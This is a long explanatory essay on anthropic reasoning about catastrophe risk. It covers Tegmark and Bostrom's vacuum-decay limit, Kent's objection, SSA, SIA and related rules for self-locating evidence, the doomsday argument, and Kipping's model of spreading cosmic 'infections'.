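Both newer histories give limits at least as strong as the original ones. The limits differ most at 95%, where the limit can double, and least at 99.9%.

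Planets that have not yet formed make little difference to the limit. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* estimates that Earth formed before 92% of the similar planets the universe will ever have, but if τ is only a few billion years, very few of those future planets will ever have observers. Even if stars kept forming at today's rate forever, the 95% limit in the second row would fall only from 5.0 to about 4.6 billion years.

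### From natural catastrophes to accelerators

Tegmark and Bostrom rounded their strictest limit to one natural catastrophe per billion years, or 10^−9 a year. From the Brookhaven report, they took a ratio of 1,000 natural accidents to each accelerator accident. Dividing the natural limit by 1,000 gives a limit of 10^−12 a year on the risk from accelerators, which they called "reassuringly small".

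Tegmark and Bostrom stated that their limit does not in general apply to disasters that only technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or extinction through engineered microbes. Such disasters happen after observers have evolved. If they destroy only the civilization that causes them, even common disasters do not change the formation dates that observers find.

### Kent's objection

Tegmark and Bostrom's paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 December 2005. Eight days later Adrian Kent, who had earlier criticized the strangelet limits, posted *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, arguing that the derivation contained a fundamental error. The factor e^(−t/τ) lowers a planet's chances because of dangers that arose before the planet existed, but most of the feared catastrophes cannot have that effect. An asteroid can't hit a planet that hasn't formed yet, and a strangelet or black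 hole that arrived before the planet's solar system existed would probably not have stayed nearby.

Suppose two planets formed 5 and 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and each needs 4.6 billion years to produce observers. If catastrophes strike only existing planets, both have the same chance of surviving that long, e^(−4.6/τ). The proportions of early and late observers are then the same for every τ, so we can't infer anything about the danger from Earth's formation date. But if the catastrophe is vacuum decay, a bubble that passed through before a planet formed would have prevented it from forming. The two regions then have to remain intact for 9.6 and 13.7 billion years, so the later planet is less likely to produce observers.

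If Kent's objection is right, the limit therefore still applies to vacuum decay but not to most of the other catastrophes. Tegmark and Bostrom had already acknowledged part of the problem in the supplement to their paper, where they wrote that the limit covered black holes and strangelets if a collapsing planet released particles that set off a chain reaction and permanently sterilized its surroundings. Without such a chain reaction, they relied on the fact that none of the Solar System's other planets has collapsed. Even a chain reaction meets Kent's condition only if it also prevents habitable planets from forming there later.

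Kent added that, on the Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions, natural events would be only ten times as frequent as accelerator accidents, not 1,000 times. A natural limit of 10^−9 a year would then allow an accelerator risk of 10^−10. Kent also disputed that a risk of 10^−12 is reassuringly small, because the accident would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations. Kent thought regulators would not accept a comparable risk from radiation.

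Kent withdrew the comment on 18 December, two days after posting it. The only reason on record is a note that a revised version would appear "in due course", but none seems to have followed. Tegmark and Bostrom posted a revised version of their paper on the day of the withdrawal. The two events may be connected, but there is no mention of their revision in the withdrawal notice.

Their expanded paper says more about black holes and strangelets. The supplement used only the planets of the Solar System as outside evidence, and the expanded paper adds other stars and their planets. None of this evidence depends on when Earth formed, so Kent's objection does not affect it. The objection still holds, because it rests on a simple point of probability that the withdrawal did not refute.

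### Bubbles from the whole past light cone

For vacuum decay, a constant rate of destruction is also the wrong model, because the past light cone grows with time. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the light cone's volume after a time t is πt⁴/3, in units where the speed of light is 1. Let τ now be the age at which the expected number of bubbles to have reached a given place is one. The chance that none has arrived by time t is then

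e^(−(t/τ)⁴).

This cutoff is much sharper than the ordinary exponential. Young regions are safer than the constant-rate model implies, but the danger rises quickly as they age.

| Age of the region | Chance of survival at a constant rate | Chance of survival with bubbles from the whole light cone |
|---|---|---|
| Half of τ | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| τ | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| One and a half times τ | 0.22 | 0.006 |

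The new formula also rules out a simplification that Tegmark and Bostrom used. The chance that a region stays intact until observers evolve is now e^(−((t+s)/τ)⁴), which no longer splits into one factor for t and another for s. The unknown time that evolution takes therefore stays in the answer, and we have to assume a value for it.

If we take 4.6 billion years, as on Earth, and the steady formation history that reproduced the original limits, the 95% limit rises from 2.5 to about 11.8 billion years. This longer limit still allows a slightly higher risk today, because the chance of destruction per year is 4t³/τ⁴, where τ is the time being limited and t is the age of the universe, so it grows as the universe ages. At the present age of 13.7 billion years, the new limit allows a risk of one in 1.9 billion a year, compared with one in 2.5 billion under the constant-rate limit. The expansion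 of the universe changes the exact formula, but the danger still rises with time.

### Using the whole history

Thomas argues that Tegmark and Bostrom made a simple problem complicated and lost evidence in the process. They take it as given that observers evolved here and use only the lateness of Earth's formation. But our region of space has escaped vacuum decay for 13.7 billion years, and for anyone who accepts that survival is evidence, this limits τ directly:

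e^(−13.7/τ) = 0.05, which gives τ ≈ 4.6 billion years.

Thomas rounds this down to 4.5 billion years. At 99% and 99.9% confidence, the same formula gives 3.0 and 2.0 billion years. All three limits are about 1.8 times as strong as Tegmark and Bostrom's, because their method, with the steady formation history, in effect used only 7.5 of the 13.7 billion years.

Besides the fact that we have survived, we know that Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang and that observers took roughly another 4.6 billion to appear. But Thomas assumes, as Tegmark and Bostrom do, that neither of these times depends on τ, so they drop out of the comparison, just as the time humans took to become observers did for humanity's track record. This leaves e^(−13.7/τ), so Earth's formation date adds nothing once we have counted the whole period of survival. We also don't need a model of when planets formed,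 which removes the largest source of uncertainty in the original calculation.

With the light-cone formula, the direct method requires (13.7/τ)⁴ to be no more than 3, so τ must be at least 10.4 billion years. This limit is slightly weaker than the 11.8 billion years from the formation date, even though the direct method uses more evidence, because the direct 95% test uses the fraction of regions that survive, while the formation-date test uses the fraction of observers on planets that formed at least as late as ours. If we instead compare the likelihoods of different values of τ, the full history is always stronger evidence against short timescales than the formation date is.

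The starting point of 13.7 billion years makes sense only for catastrophes that could have prevented Earth from forming, as Kent's objection implies. For accidents that strike existing planets, only Earth's age counts, and the limit stays at 1.5 billion years.

### An argument that the vacuum must decay soon

The anthropic arguments so far have set a lower limit on τ. The physicist Don Page used one to set an upper limit, concluding that our vacuum should decay within about 20 billion years. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) describes the argument and its background.

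The expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the cause is a constant energy of empty space, then in tens of billions of years almost nothing else will affect the expansion, which will continue for ever. Space will then have a temperature of about 2 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. Random fluctuations in it will always have a tiny chance of assembling a complicated object, and will very occasionally do so. One such object could be a brain with a full set of false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain.

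Any given portion of the universe produces a limited number of ordinary observers, who evolve on planets around stars, because the stars burn out. Boltzmann brains keep appearing in an ever larger volume, so the ratio of them to ordinary observers grows without limit. Some of them would have exactly your present memories and thoughts. If you are equally likely to be any observer with those memories and thoughts, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, and your next experience should be incoherent. But our experience remains orderly. Page concluded that the least unattractive solution is for the vacuum to decay before Boltzmann brains can outnumber ordinary observers.

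The decay has to be fast enough to keep up with the expansion of space, even though Boltzmann brains take so long to appear. In the far future, the volume of space will grow by a factor of about 20 (e³) every 17 billion years or so. If an average of κ bubbles form in that time within the distance a signal can cross, the fraction of space that remains intact falls by a factor of e^κ. When κ is less than 3, the intact volume keeps growing, and the number of Boltzmann brains still has no limit. Page's argument therefore leads to a timescale of billions of years instead of a far longer one.

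The required rate, about 3 × 10^−4 decays per billion years per cubic gigaparsec, is compatible with everything we have seen, including our survival and Earth's formation date. It implies far fewer than one bubble in our past light cone so far. But the calculated rate for the Higgs vacuum, 10^−871 in the same units, is too low by more than 860 powers of ten. For Page's conclusion to hold, the vacuum would have to decay in some other, unknown way.

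De Simone and colleagues reply that the comparison between the two kinds of observer may be badly defined. In many theories of the early universe, the rapid expansion called inflation never ends everywhere and produces endless new regions like ours, so ordinary observers are infinite in number too. To compare two infinite populations, physicists need a counting rule, called a measure, and different measures give different ratios. Under the measure De Simone and colleagues favour, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers is finite, and it can be small if the rates at which brains form and vacua decay meet certain conditions. These conditions don't require our own vacuum to decay within 20 billion years.

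Nobody has derived the correct measure from a basic principle. Physicists usually test a proposed measure by checking whether it makes absurd predictions, such as that most observers are Boltzmann brains. Someone who is more confident that the vacuum is long-lived than that the measure is correct can therefore reject the measure. One simple measure, which counts everything that happens before a fixed time, fails because it gives too much weight to young regions. It implies that humans should have evolved very early in cosmic history, when conditions were still hostile to life.

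One could also deny other premises of Page's argument. The energy of empty space might not be constant, in which case the universe might never reach the state where Boltzmann brains accumulate. The argument also depends on the assumption that a brain is a kind of computer, so that a copy formed by chance and running the same program would have the same thoughts as the original. De Simone and colleagues state this assumption, and anyone who rejects it has no reason to count the copies as people they might be.

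## Test the limit under different rules for self-locating evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on vacuum decay uses only the date when Earth formed, while Thomas also counts the survival of our region of space as evidence. Which approach is right depends on which rule for self-locating evidence one accepts. A simplified example shows how much the rules differ and when the anthropic shadow remains.

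### Planets from two dates

Suppose that planets form only 5 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, in equal numbers. Observers take 4.5 billion years to evolve, so they appear at 9.5 or 13.5 billion years unless vacuum decay destroys their region first. We find ourselves on a late planet. Is this evidence against a τ of 1 billion years, compared with a vacuum that never decays?

If the vacuum never decays, half of all observers live on late planets. If τ is 1 billion years and the rate is constant, a fraction e^(−9.5) of early planets and e^(−13.5) of late ones produce observers. The share of observers who live on late planets is then

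e^(−13.5)/(e^(−9.5) + e^(−13.5)) ≈ 0.018.

If the universe is large enough that observers exist somewhere under either hypothesis, SSA treats us as a random draw from those observers. The likelihood is then 0.018 under the short timescale and 0.5 under the other hypothesis, a ratio of 0.036, or about 1 to 28. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses would now give the short timescale a probability of 3.5%.

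SIA compares the number of observers in our situation instead of their share. The universe with decay has e^(−13.5) times as many observers on late planets as the universe without it, or about 1 for every 730,000. This is also the chance that a single region survives for 13.5 billion years when τ is 1 billion years.

Under SIA, our survival counts in full as evidence against a short timescale, because SIA treats our existence as evidence and SSA does not. If τ is 1 billion years, the universe contains about 26,000 times fewer observers in total, so our existence counts against that timescale by the same factor, before we consider when our planet formed. Our planet's late formation multiplies this by 28, the same factor as under SSA, for a combined factor of about 730,000.

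Neal (2006) shows in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the choice of reference class makes no difference when SIA is combined with SSA's random draw. Let C be the number of observers in the reference class and D the number who have exactly our evidence. SIA multiplies a hypothesis's probability by C, and the random draw multiplies it by D/C. The product is D for any reference class that includes everyone who could have had our evidence.

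The gap between SSA and SIA also depends on the size of the universe. Under SSA too, our existence is evidence against a hypothesis that makes it unlikely that anyone exists anywhere. The table shows SSA's likelihood ratio for universes with different numbers of planets, where half the planets are early and half are late.

| Number of planets | Likelihood ratio under SSA |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000027 |
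| 2,000 | 0.0026 |
| 20,000 | 0.019 |
| 200,000 or more | 0.036 |

With only two planets, SSA's ratio is about 1 to 365,000, within a factor of two of SIA's. Under SSA, survival loses most of its weight as evidence only when there are enough planets for a few to survive by luck.

### One world and many

People often apply the anthropic shadow to the Cold War, arguing that we can't learn how dangerous it was from having survived it. Suppose humanity is the only intelligent species, and the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. Both are equally plausible at first. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives.

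Someone born after the war can rule out every history that ended in extinction. The remaining histories have prior probabilities of 0.5 × 0.01 under the high risk and 0.5 × 0.9 under the low risk. Half of the people in each remaining history live after the war, so being one of them does not favour either risk level. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 in favour of the low risk, and the probability of the high risk falls from 50% to 1.1%.

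SSA and SIA both give that answer. Under SIA, she assigns the high risk a probability of only 35% before she learns when she was born, because high-risk worlds contain fewer people on average. Learning that she was born after the war then changes her estimate less, and she also ends at 1.1%. The two rules can give different answers only if the remaining hypotheses contain different numbers of people, and here every remaining history contains two billion.

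Suppose there are a great many planets like ours, and the risk is either 99% on all of them or 10% on all of them. Survivors exist in both cases. With the high risk, 1% of planets survive, so about 1 person in 100 lives after the war. With the low risk, about 47 in 100 do. An SSA reasoner who counts everyone on these planets gives the high risk a probability of 2.0%. Her survival is slightly weaker evidence than before, but it still counts heavily against the high risk.

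To keep the estimate at 50%, she has to exclude everyone born before the war from her reference class. Everyone left in the class is a survivor under both hypotheses, so her survival has a likelihood of 1 whatever the risk. The same restriction removes the evidence from the two-date example, because the likelihood ratio is 1 if we compare ourselves only with observers on late planets.

Even this narrow class produces a shadow only if the danger is the same on every planet. Suppose half of the planets in one universe are high-risk and half are low-risk. For every 100 planets of each kind, one high-risk planet and 90 low-risk planets survive, so 1.1% of people born after the war live on a high-risk planet. A survivor should then assign a 1.1% probability to her planet being high-risk, even if she compares herself only with other survivors.

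An anthropic shadow therefore requires many inhabited worlds under every hypothesis, a danger common to all of them, and a reference class limited to survivors at our stage. The danger from supervolcanoes probably varies from planet to planet, but the vacuum's decay rate depends on the laws of physics, so it is probably the same throughout our part of the universe. If that part is very large, vacuum decay meets the first two conditions, and only the choice of reference class remains in dispute.

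### Is the narrow reference class reasonable?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom did not argue for such a class in their original paper on the anthropic shadow. It is also hard to define outside a simplified example. Observers "at our stage" might be those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after their ancestors developed language. Each definition gives a different group and potentially a different estimate.

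Neal generalizes the comparison between Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars into a test for any reference class. In this test, every late planet has a companion, an observer whom vacuum decay can't harm. If a planet survives, its inhabitants and their companion share everything they know, so they should end up with the same estimate of τ.

If τ is 1 billion years, only one in 730,000 companions would have a surviving planet to talk to, so a companion whose planet has survived has strong evidence against that short timescale. Inhabitants of late planets all have companions under either hypothesis, so if they compare themselves only with each other, having a companion is not evidence for either one. The two sides follow the same rule and have the same information, but their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of 730,000.

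Neal shows that companions who use SSA can generally agree only if they share a reference class that includes both of them. In this example, leaving aside the early planets, both would then get a ratio of about 1 to 365,000. A defender of the shadow could reply that no such companions exist, but then the inhabitants would have to change their estimate of τ if someone gave every planet a companion, even if the companions told them nothing new.

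A wider reference class avoids the anthropic shadow, but SSA's answer still depends on which wider class is chosen. The table shows SSA's answers under several of them for the two-date example in a large universe.

| Members of the reference class | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Observers on late planets | 1 |
| Observers on all planets | 0.036 |
| The same observers and, on each planet, an equal number of animals that live a billion years after it forms | 0.002 |
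| Observers on all planets and an equally large population that vacuum decay cannot reach | 0.0000027 |

In the last row, "equally large" means a group with as many observers as there would be if the vacuum never decayed. These observers might live in regions with a different, stable kind of vacuum. Because their number does not depend on τ, the share of all observers who are in our situation becomes nearly proportional to the number in our situation who survive, as under SIA.

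Bostrom holds that an anthropic argument is scientifically respectable only if its conclusion does not depend much on the choice of reference class. By this standard, none of the exact figures is reliable, but every class in the table except the narrowest gives a ratio of 0.036 or less.

### The doomsday argument

SSA has a well-known drawback, which *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) illustrates with a simple case. Suppose humanity is equally likely to die out after 100 billion people have lived or after 100 quadrillion have. You then learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the odds become a million to one in favour of early extinction, for the same reason that a low birth number made Ana favour the small world.

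This is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and attributes to the physicist Brandon Carter. It is hard to accept because it uses no evidence about asteroids, wars or diseases. SSA can even lead to confident predictions about a fair coin. Suppose you are the only person who has ever lived, and a toss tomorrow will create a million more people if it lands tails. Under SSA, you should be a million times more confident in heads than in tails, because if the coin were going to land tails, you would probably have been one of the million later people.

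Supporters of SSA can avoid these conclusions by choosing a narrower class, for example one that excludes people in the distant future. Bostrom compares this freedom to the choice of a prior, which most statisticians accept. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, does not express a belief about the world, so choosing one should not change what we believe about the facts. However, someone who escapes the doomsday argument by comparing herself only with observers at her own stage of history faces the anthropic shadow instead.

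Others accept the argument but deny that its conclusion is so bad. Brewer and colleagues call the effect mild, because real evidence about humanity's future can outweigh it. They admit it would mislead some people. A person born in Monaco who knew nothing else about countries' populations would think it 75% likely that Monaco had more people than the United States. But ordinary statistical methods also mislead the few people who see unusual data, and nobody rejects the methods for that reason.

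### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA cancels the doomsday argument because its extra weight for large populations offsets the evidence from your birth number, as it did for Ana. But this extra weight causes problems in other cases.

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns two theories of the universe that fit the ordinary evidence equally well. In Neal's version, one theory predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will consider the first theory a trillion times more likely without doing any research. If an experiment then appears to refute it, she'll conclude that the experiment went wrong, since mistakes and fraud are much more common than one in a trillion.

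SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose we knew that Earth was at the exact centre of the universe, and two theories differed only in how many observers lived elsewhere. SIA would favour neither, because under each theory there is one planet in our position. SSA would strongly favour the theory with fewer observers, because we would make up a larger share of the total.

Neal also distinguishes theories that disagree about the size of the universe from theories that disagree about how densely observers occupy a universe of fixed size. Neal draws no firm conclusion about size but thinks that SIA gives the right answer about density, because companion observers would agree with it. Hypotheses about τ concern density, since they assume the same universe with the same planets and differ only in how many of those planets survive to produce observers. Someone could therefore reject SIA's preference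 for bigger universes and still accept its limit on catastrophes.

SIA is harder to apply to infinite universes. It strongly favours theories with infinitely many observers but cannot compare them with each other, because an infinite number of observers multiplied by e^(−13.5) is still infinite. Comparing equal volumes of space gives the ratio of 1 to 730,000 again. But that requires a rule for counting observers in an infinite universe, and finding one is the same unsolved problem that arose with Boltzmann brains.

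### Conditioning on every memory

Neal proposes *full non-indexical conditioning*, which uses neither SSA nor SIA. You weigh each hypothesis by how likely it is, if the hypothesis is true, that someone somewhere has exactly your memories. The method is "non-indexical" because you don't use the further fact that this person is you.

Neal shows why the details matter with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, each number equally likely beforehand. As a participant, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some participant got this sequence, 20 participants become about 7.4 times as likely as one. But you also know that this participant has your age, taste in music and opinions on food. The chance that any one participant matches all these details is tiny, so the chance that somebody does is almost exactly proportional to the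 number of participants. Having 20 participants is then 20 times as likely as having one, the same ratio as under SIA.

In the two-date example, each observer on a late planet has the same tiny chance of having your memories. If τ is 1 billion years, there are 730,000 times fewer of these observers, so the likelihood ratio is the same as under SIA. This calculation doesn't require choosing a reference class.

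This works only if the universe is too small to contain a duplicate of you by chance. In a vast enough universe, someone with your memories would almost certainly exist under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the anthropic shadow would return. Neal restricts the method to universes in which duplicates are unlikely, arguing that extreme thought experiments often produce false paradoxes. That restriction matters here because Tegmark and Bostrom's original worry was about a universe so large that a few very lucky regions survive.

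Brewer and colleagues reject Neal's rule for a different reason. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She begins with no idea, even to the nearest power of ten, how often life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's rule, her own existence would make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand such planets. They consider this inference as presumptuous as that of Bostrom's philosopher. Because her conclusion is about density, they are objecting to the kind of conclusion that Neal defends.

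### Conditioning on being selected as well

Their alternative, *full indexical conditioning*, multiplies two probabilities: that someone with Alice's exact memories exists, and that she is the one selected at random from all observers. Let ε be the small chance that any given observer on a late planet has her memories. If L observers live on late planets and M observers exist in total, the likelihood is about

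(L × ε) × (1/M).

Since ε is the same under both hypotheses, only L/M, the share of observers on late planets, matters. In a large universe the ratio is therefore 0.036, as under SSA. A hypothesis also loses support if it makes it doubtful that anyone exists at all.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect any substantive conclusion, provided the class is large enough for the question. Their example is what Alice can learn from having been born in Wales. If she compares herself with people in the United Kingdom, the likelihood is the Welsh share of its population. If she compares herself with everyone on Earth, the likelihood is that share multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the world's population. The second factor is evidence about a different question and does not change what she learns about the original one.

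This holds when the two shares are unrelated, but when catastrophes are possible, τ affects both. The wider class includes animals living a billion years after their planet forms, so the likelihood is the share of this class who are observers, multiplied by the share of observers who live on late planets. Observers make up half of the class if the vacuum never decays, but only 3% if τ is 1 billion years, because most of the regions that contained animals did not last long enough for observers to evolve. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 0.036 to 0.002, so the two classes give different limits even though both include every observer on every planet.

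Brewer and colleagues present their argument as intuitive and leave a formal theory of reference classes for later work. They explain in an appendix that linked unknowns contribute an extra factor to the likelihood. Their rule gives a clearer reason for SSA's calculation, but it does not determine how strong the limit on τ should be.

A reference class that is too small fails in a different way. If Alice selects only from observers on late planets, M equals L, the likelihood no longer depends on τ, and she loses the evidence. If she narrows the class to herself, the second factor disappears and she recovers all of the evidence, with Neal's ratio of 1 to 730,000.

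### Matching known chances

Thomas's rule that people should match their confidence to known chances once they know who they are also blocks the doomsday argument. Under this rule, if early extinction has a known chance of 1/2, you should give it a probability of 1/2 after learning that you are the 70 billionth person. Thomas accepts the implication that before learning this, you should have been almost certain that humanity would have a long future.

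The same principle settles the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

If she learns that it is Monday, she knows the day whichever way the coin landed, so heads should have a probability of 1/2. Suppose she learns instead that it is either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails. Each outcome again leaves only one possible day, so heads should still have a probability of 1/2. Monday after heads is therefore as likely as Monday after tails, and as likely as Tuesday after tails. The three possibilities are equally likely when she first wakes, so heads then has a probability of 1/3.

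Thomas generalizes this result, proving that people who can't tell exactly where they are should weight the chance of each hypothesis by the expected number of people in their situation. If a fair coin had determined whether the vacuum could decay, the two-date example would give the same ratio as SIA, 1 to 730,000. No known chance process set the real value of τ, but Thomas suggests treating ordinary judgements of plausibility like these chances, because a physicist who calls two theories equally plausible is not imagining that she has forgotten who she is.

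Duplicates are the main difficulty for this rule too. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people of the long future were a million copies of the 100 billion people of the short one. You could not know which copy you were, so you would have to be almost certain of the long future. Thomas reluctantly accepts this result, but adds that duplicates make no difference to an ordinary coin toss because their number does not depend on it. With vacuum decay, their number does depend on what we are trying to find out. In a universe with many copies of us, the full evidence from survival therefore relies on the same preference for hypotheses with more duplicates.

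### Choosing without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what an observer should do rather than what she should believe. People in the same situation will make the same choice for the same reasons. Each should therefore choose the option that gives the best overall result if all of them choose it, using the ordinary probabilities of the hypotheses with no adjustment for self-location.

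Suppose every civilization on a late planet can accept the same bet. It loses one unit if the vacuum never decays and wins some larger amount if τ is 1 billion years. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2. How large the prize must be depends on what the civilizations value:

- If they care about the total won by everyone, the prize must exceed 730,000 units, because so few civilizations would be left to collect it.
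- If they care about the average over all observers, early and late, 28 units are enough.
- If they care only about the average among observers on late planets, any prize above one unit is enough.

These are the betting odds of SIA, SSA and the anthropic shadow. *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* describes a similar link, in which people who want to maximize average welfare act as SSA recommends and as if they believed the doomsday argument. A benefit to people alive now raises humanity's average welfare a million times more if 100 billion people ever live than if 100 quadrillion do, so the short future gets more weight in their choices. An earlier post, *doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, attributes this behaviour to their preferences rather than to a higher probability of extinction.

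This approach does not let a physicist work out how likely a short τ is. She might want to know that even if no decision depended on it, and she might not share any of the three sets of values. Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory of decision. The approach does, however, expose a practical problem with the shadow. Suppose you must cross a gorge and return, using either of two bridges each way. One collapses in 999 of every 1,000 crossings and the other in one of every 1,000, but you don't know which is which. You choose at random and get across. If you could learn nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to return by the same bridge. But a traveller who always returns by the same bridge survives both crossings about half the time, while one who always switches survives about once in 1,000 attempts.

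### How the limits compare

To turn the example with a τ of 1 billion years into a limit, we can find the τ at which our evidence is 20 times less likely than if the vacuum never decayed. Under SIA, the calculation is the same as for Thomas's direct limit and gives 4.5 billion years. Under SSA, with all observers in a large universe, the limit is 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's limits are higher because many real planets formed more than 4 billion years before Earth.

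| Rule | Does our position count against frequent natural catastrophes? | Likelihood ratio for τ = 1 billion years | Limit on τ, in billions of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Yes, with the full weight of survival | 1 to 730,000 | 4.5 |
| Matching known chances | Yes, with the full weight of survival | 1 to 730,000 | 4.5 |
| Full non-indexical conditioning, duplicates of us unlikely | Yes, with the full weight of survival | 1 to 730,000 | 4.5 |
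| Full non-indexical conditioning, duplicates of us certain | No | 1 to 1 | None |
| SSA, all observers, only two planets | Yes, with nearly the full weight of survival | 1 to 365,000 | 3.7 |
| SSA or full indexical conditioning, all observers, large universe | Yes, but only through Earth's late formation | 1 to 28 | 1.1 |
| SSA, only observers on late planets, large universe | No | 1 to 1 | None |
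| Anthropic decision theory | It gives no probability, only a choice | Betting odds from 1 to 730,000 up to 1 to 1 | Depends on values |

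## Extend the limit to accidents that spread from other civilizations

The limits so far concern natural catastrophes. But if another civilization had triggered vacuum decay close enough and early enough for the bubble to have reached us by now, we would not be here either. Our survival may therefore also limit estimates of how often other civilizations cause accidents that spread.

### A limit on a product

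Let Λ (capital lambda) be the expected number of civilizations in our past light cone that became able to trigger a spreading accident, and let q be the chance that each of them did. Assume that civilizations arise independently and that the destruction travels at nearly the speed of light, so that any such accident in our past light cone would already have reached us. The expected number of accidents is then Λq, and the chance that there were none is

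e^(−Λq).

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives Λq ≈ 3. So if our survival counts in full as evidence, it limits the product Λq to at most about 3 at 95% confidence, but does not limit q by itself.

If Λ is 1,000,000, then q can be at most three in a million. If Λ is 0.1, the formula allows any q up to 30, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if every capable civilization triggered an accident, we would still have had a 90% chance of surviving.

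Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that properly accounting for the scientific uncertainties makes it quite possible that we are alone in the observable universe. Suppose we give equal probability to a Λ of 1,000,000 and a Λ of 0.1. If one civilization in 1,000 triggers an accident, we could have survived only in the second case, so the likelihood of our survival is about 0.5. If no civilization ever does, the likelihood is 1. Our survival therefore only halves the odds of the dangerous hypothesis, but anyone who still accepts it has to conclude that civilizations are rare.

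The chance q also depends on whether the laws of physics allow the accident, and those laws are the same for every civilization. Suppose there is a 25% chance that technology can trigger vacuum decay, and that if it can, one capable civilization in 1,000 does so. With a Λ of 10,000, our chance of surviving would be e^(−10) if technology can trigger decay, so our survival would reduce the 25% to about 0.0015%. With a Λ of 0.1, the 25% would hardly change.

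### How few accidents would fill the universe

Expressing these limits in terms of galaxies requires a model of how destruction spreads through an expanding universe. The astronomer David Kipping built a deliberately simple one in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, published in June 2026. The paper extends an argument by Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who reasoned that self-copying probes could have crossed our galaxy many times by now. Since none has taken over the Solar System, they concluded that nobody in the galaxy had ever launched any.

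Kipping models any "infection" that starts in one galaxy, spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers like us. The model has three parameters:

- the spawn rate λ, which is how often an infection starts in each galaxy;
- the speed u at which the front advances;
- the earliest time t₀ at which an infection can start.

The fraction of galaxies affected by time t is

f = 1 − e^(−A−B), where A = λ(t − t₀) and B = (4π/3)nλu³ ∫ D(t′)³ dt′.

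A is the expected number of infections that started within a given galaxy, and B is the expected number of fronts that have reached it from elsewhere. n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and uD(t′) is the distance a front covers if it starts at time t′, measured on a map that expands with the universe. Cubing this distance gives the volume from which a front could have arrived, and the integral adds up these volumes for every starting time from t₀ to t. D(t′) is the sum of the short intervals of time after t′, each divided by the size of the universe at that moment relative to today.

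The formula still holds if a front destroys a civilization that would later have started its own front. The first front would have reached every place before the second, so counting the second doesn't change the result. For the same reason, Λ should include civilizations that would have arisen if no earlier accident had prevented them.

Kipping considers two starting times. The later one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 4.5 billion years for evolution after the formation of the oldest well-dated small planets. The earlier one is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because nothing is known to have prevented rocky planets from forming almost at once. The table shows how rare infections could be and still affect half of the universe by today.

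| Speed of the front | Earliest start, in billions of years | Infections needed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 | 1 per million galaxies |
| Nearly light speed | 4.5 | 1 per billion galaxies |

A front moving ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume, which explains the difference between the last two rows. Affecting 99.9% of the universe takes only about ten times as many infections as affecting half of it, because ln 1000 is about ten times ln 2. At a tenth of light speed, reaching 99.9% takes about one infection for every 10^16 stars.

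For fronts that move at nearly light speed, A + B is practically equal to Λq. Accidents affect half the universe when Λq is 0.69. The 95% limit of 3 allows about four times as many accidents as that, or one per 230 million galaxies. If each galaxy had produced one capable civilization on average since the earlier starting time, Λ would be about 700 million and q could be at most 4 × 10^−9. Whatever the value of Λ, the chance of a front reaching us in any given year would be at most about one in a billion.

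Kipping presents the result as a fine-tuning problem because the spawn rate has to be around 10^−20 per star per billion years to be consistent with our existence. Kipping compares this to the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which is about 10^120 times smaller than the value quantum theory would naturally suggest. But the spawn rate combines how often civilizations arise with how often they start infections, and either could be small enough by itself. If only a handful of civilizations have arisen among 10^20 stars, the spawn rate could be this small even if they were not unusually careful.

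### From probes to vacuum decay

Kipping mainly has probes in mind, but bubbles of new vacuum spread in the same way. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) use nearly the same formula for civilizations that expand between galaxies. They describe the geometry as almost identical to that of bubbles in a cosmological phase transition.

The model fits vacuum decay better than it fits probes in one respect. A bubble needs no fuel or instructions, so the obstacles proposed for probes could not stop it. Carl Sagan and William Newman objected to Tipler that probes might deliberately avoid inhabited systems, or that some civilizations might build machines to destroy the probes. Others have argued that a wave of settlement would stall and leave large gaps.

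We know that machines can travel between stars, at least slowly, but nobody knows whether any technology can trigger vacuum decay. The spawn rate for vacuum decay could therefore be exactly zero even if the universe has many ambitious civilizations.

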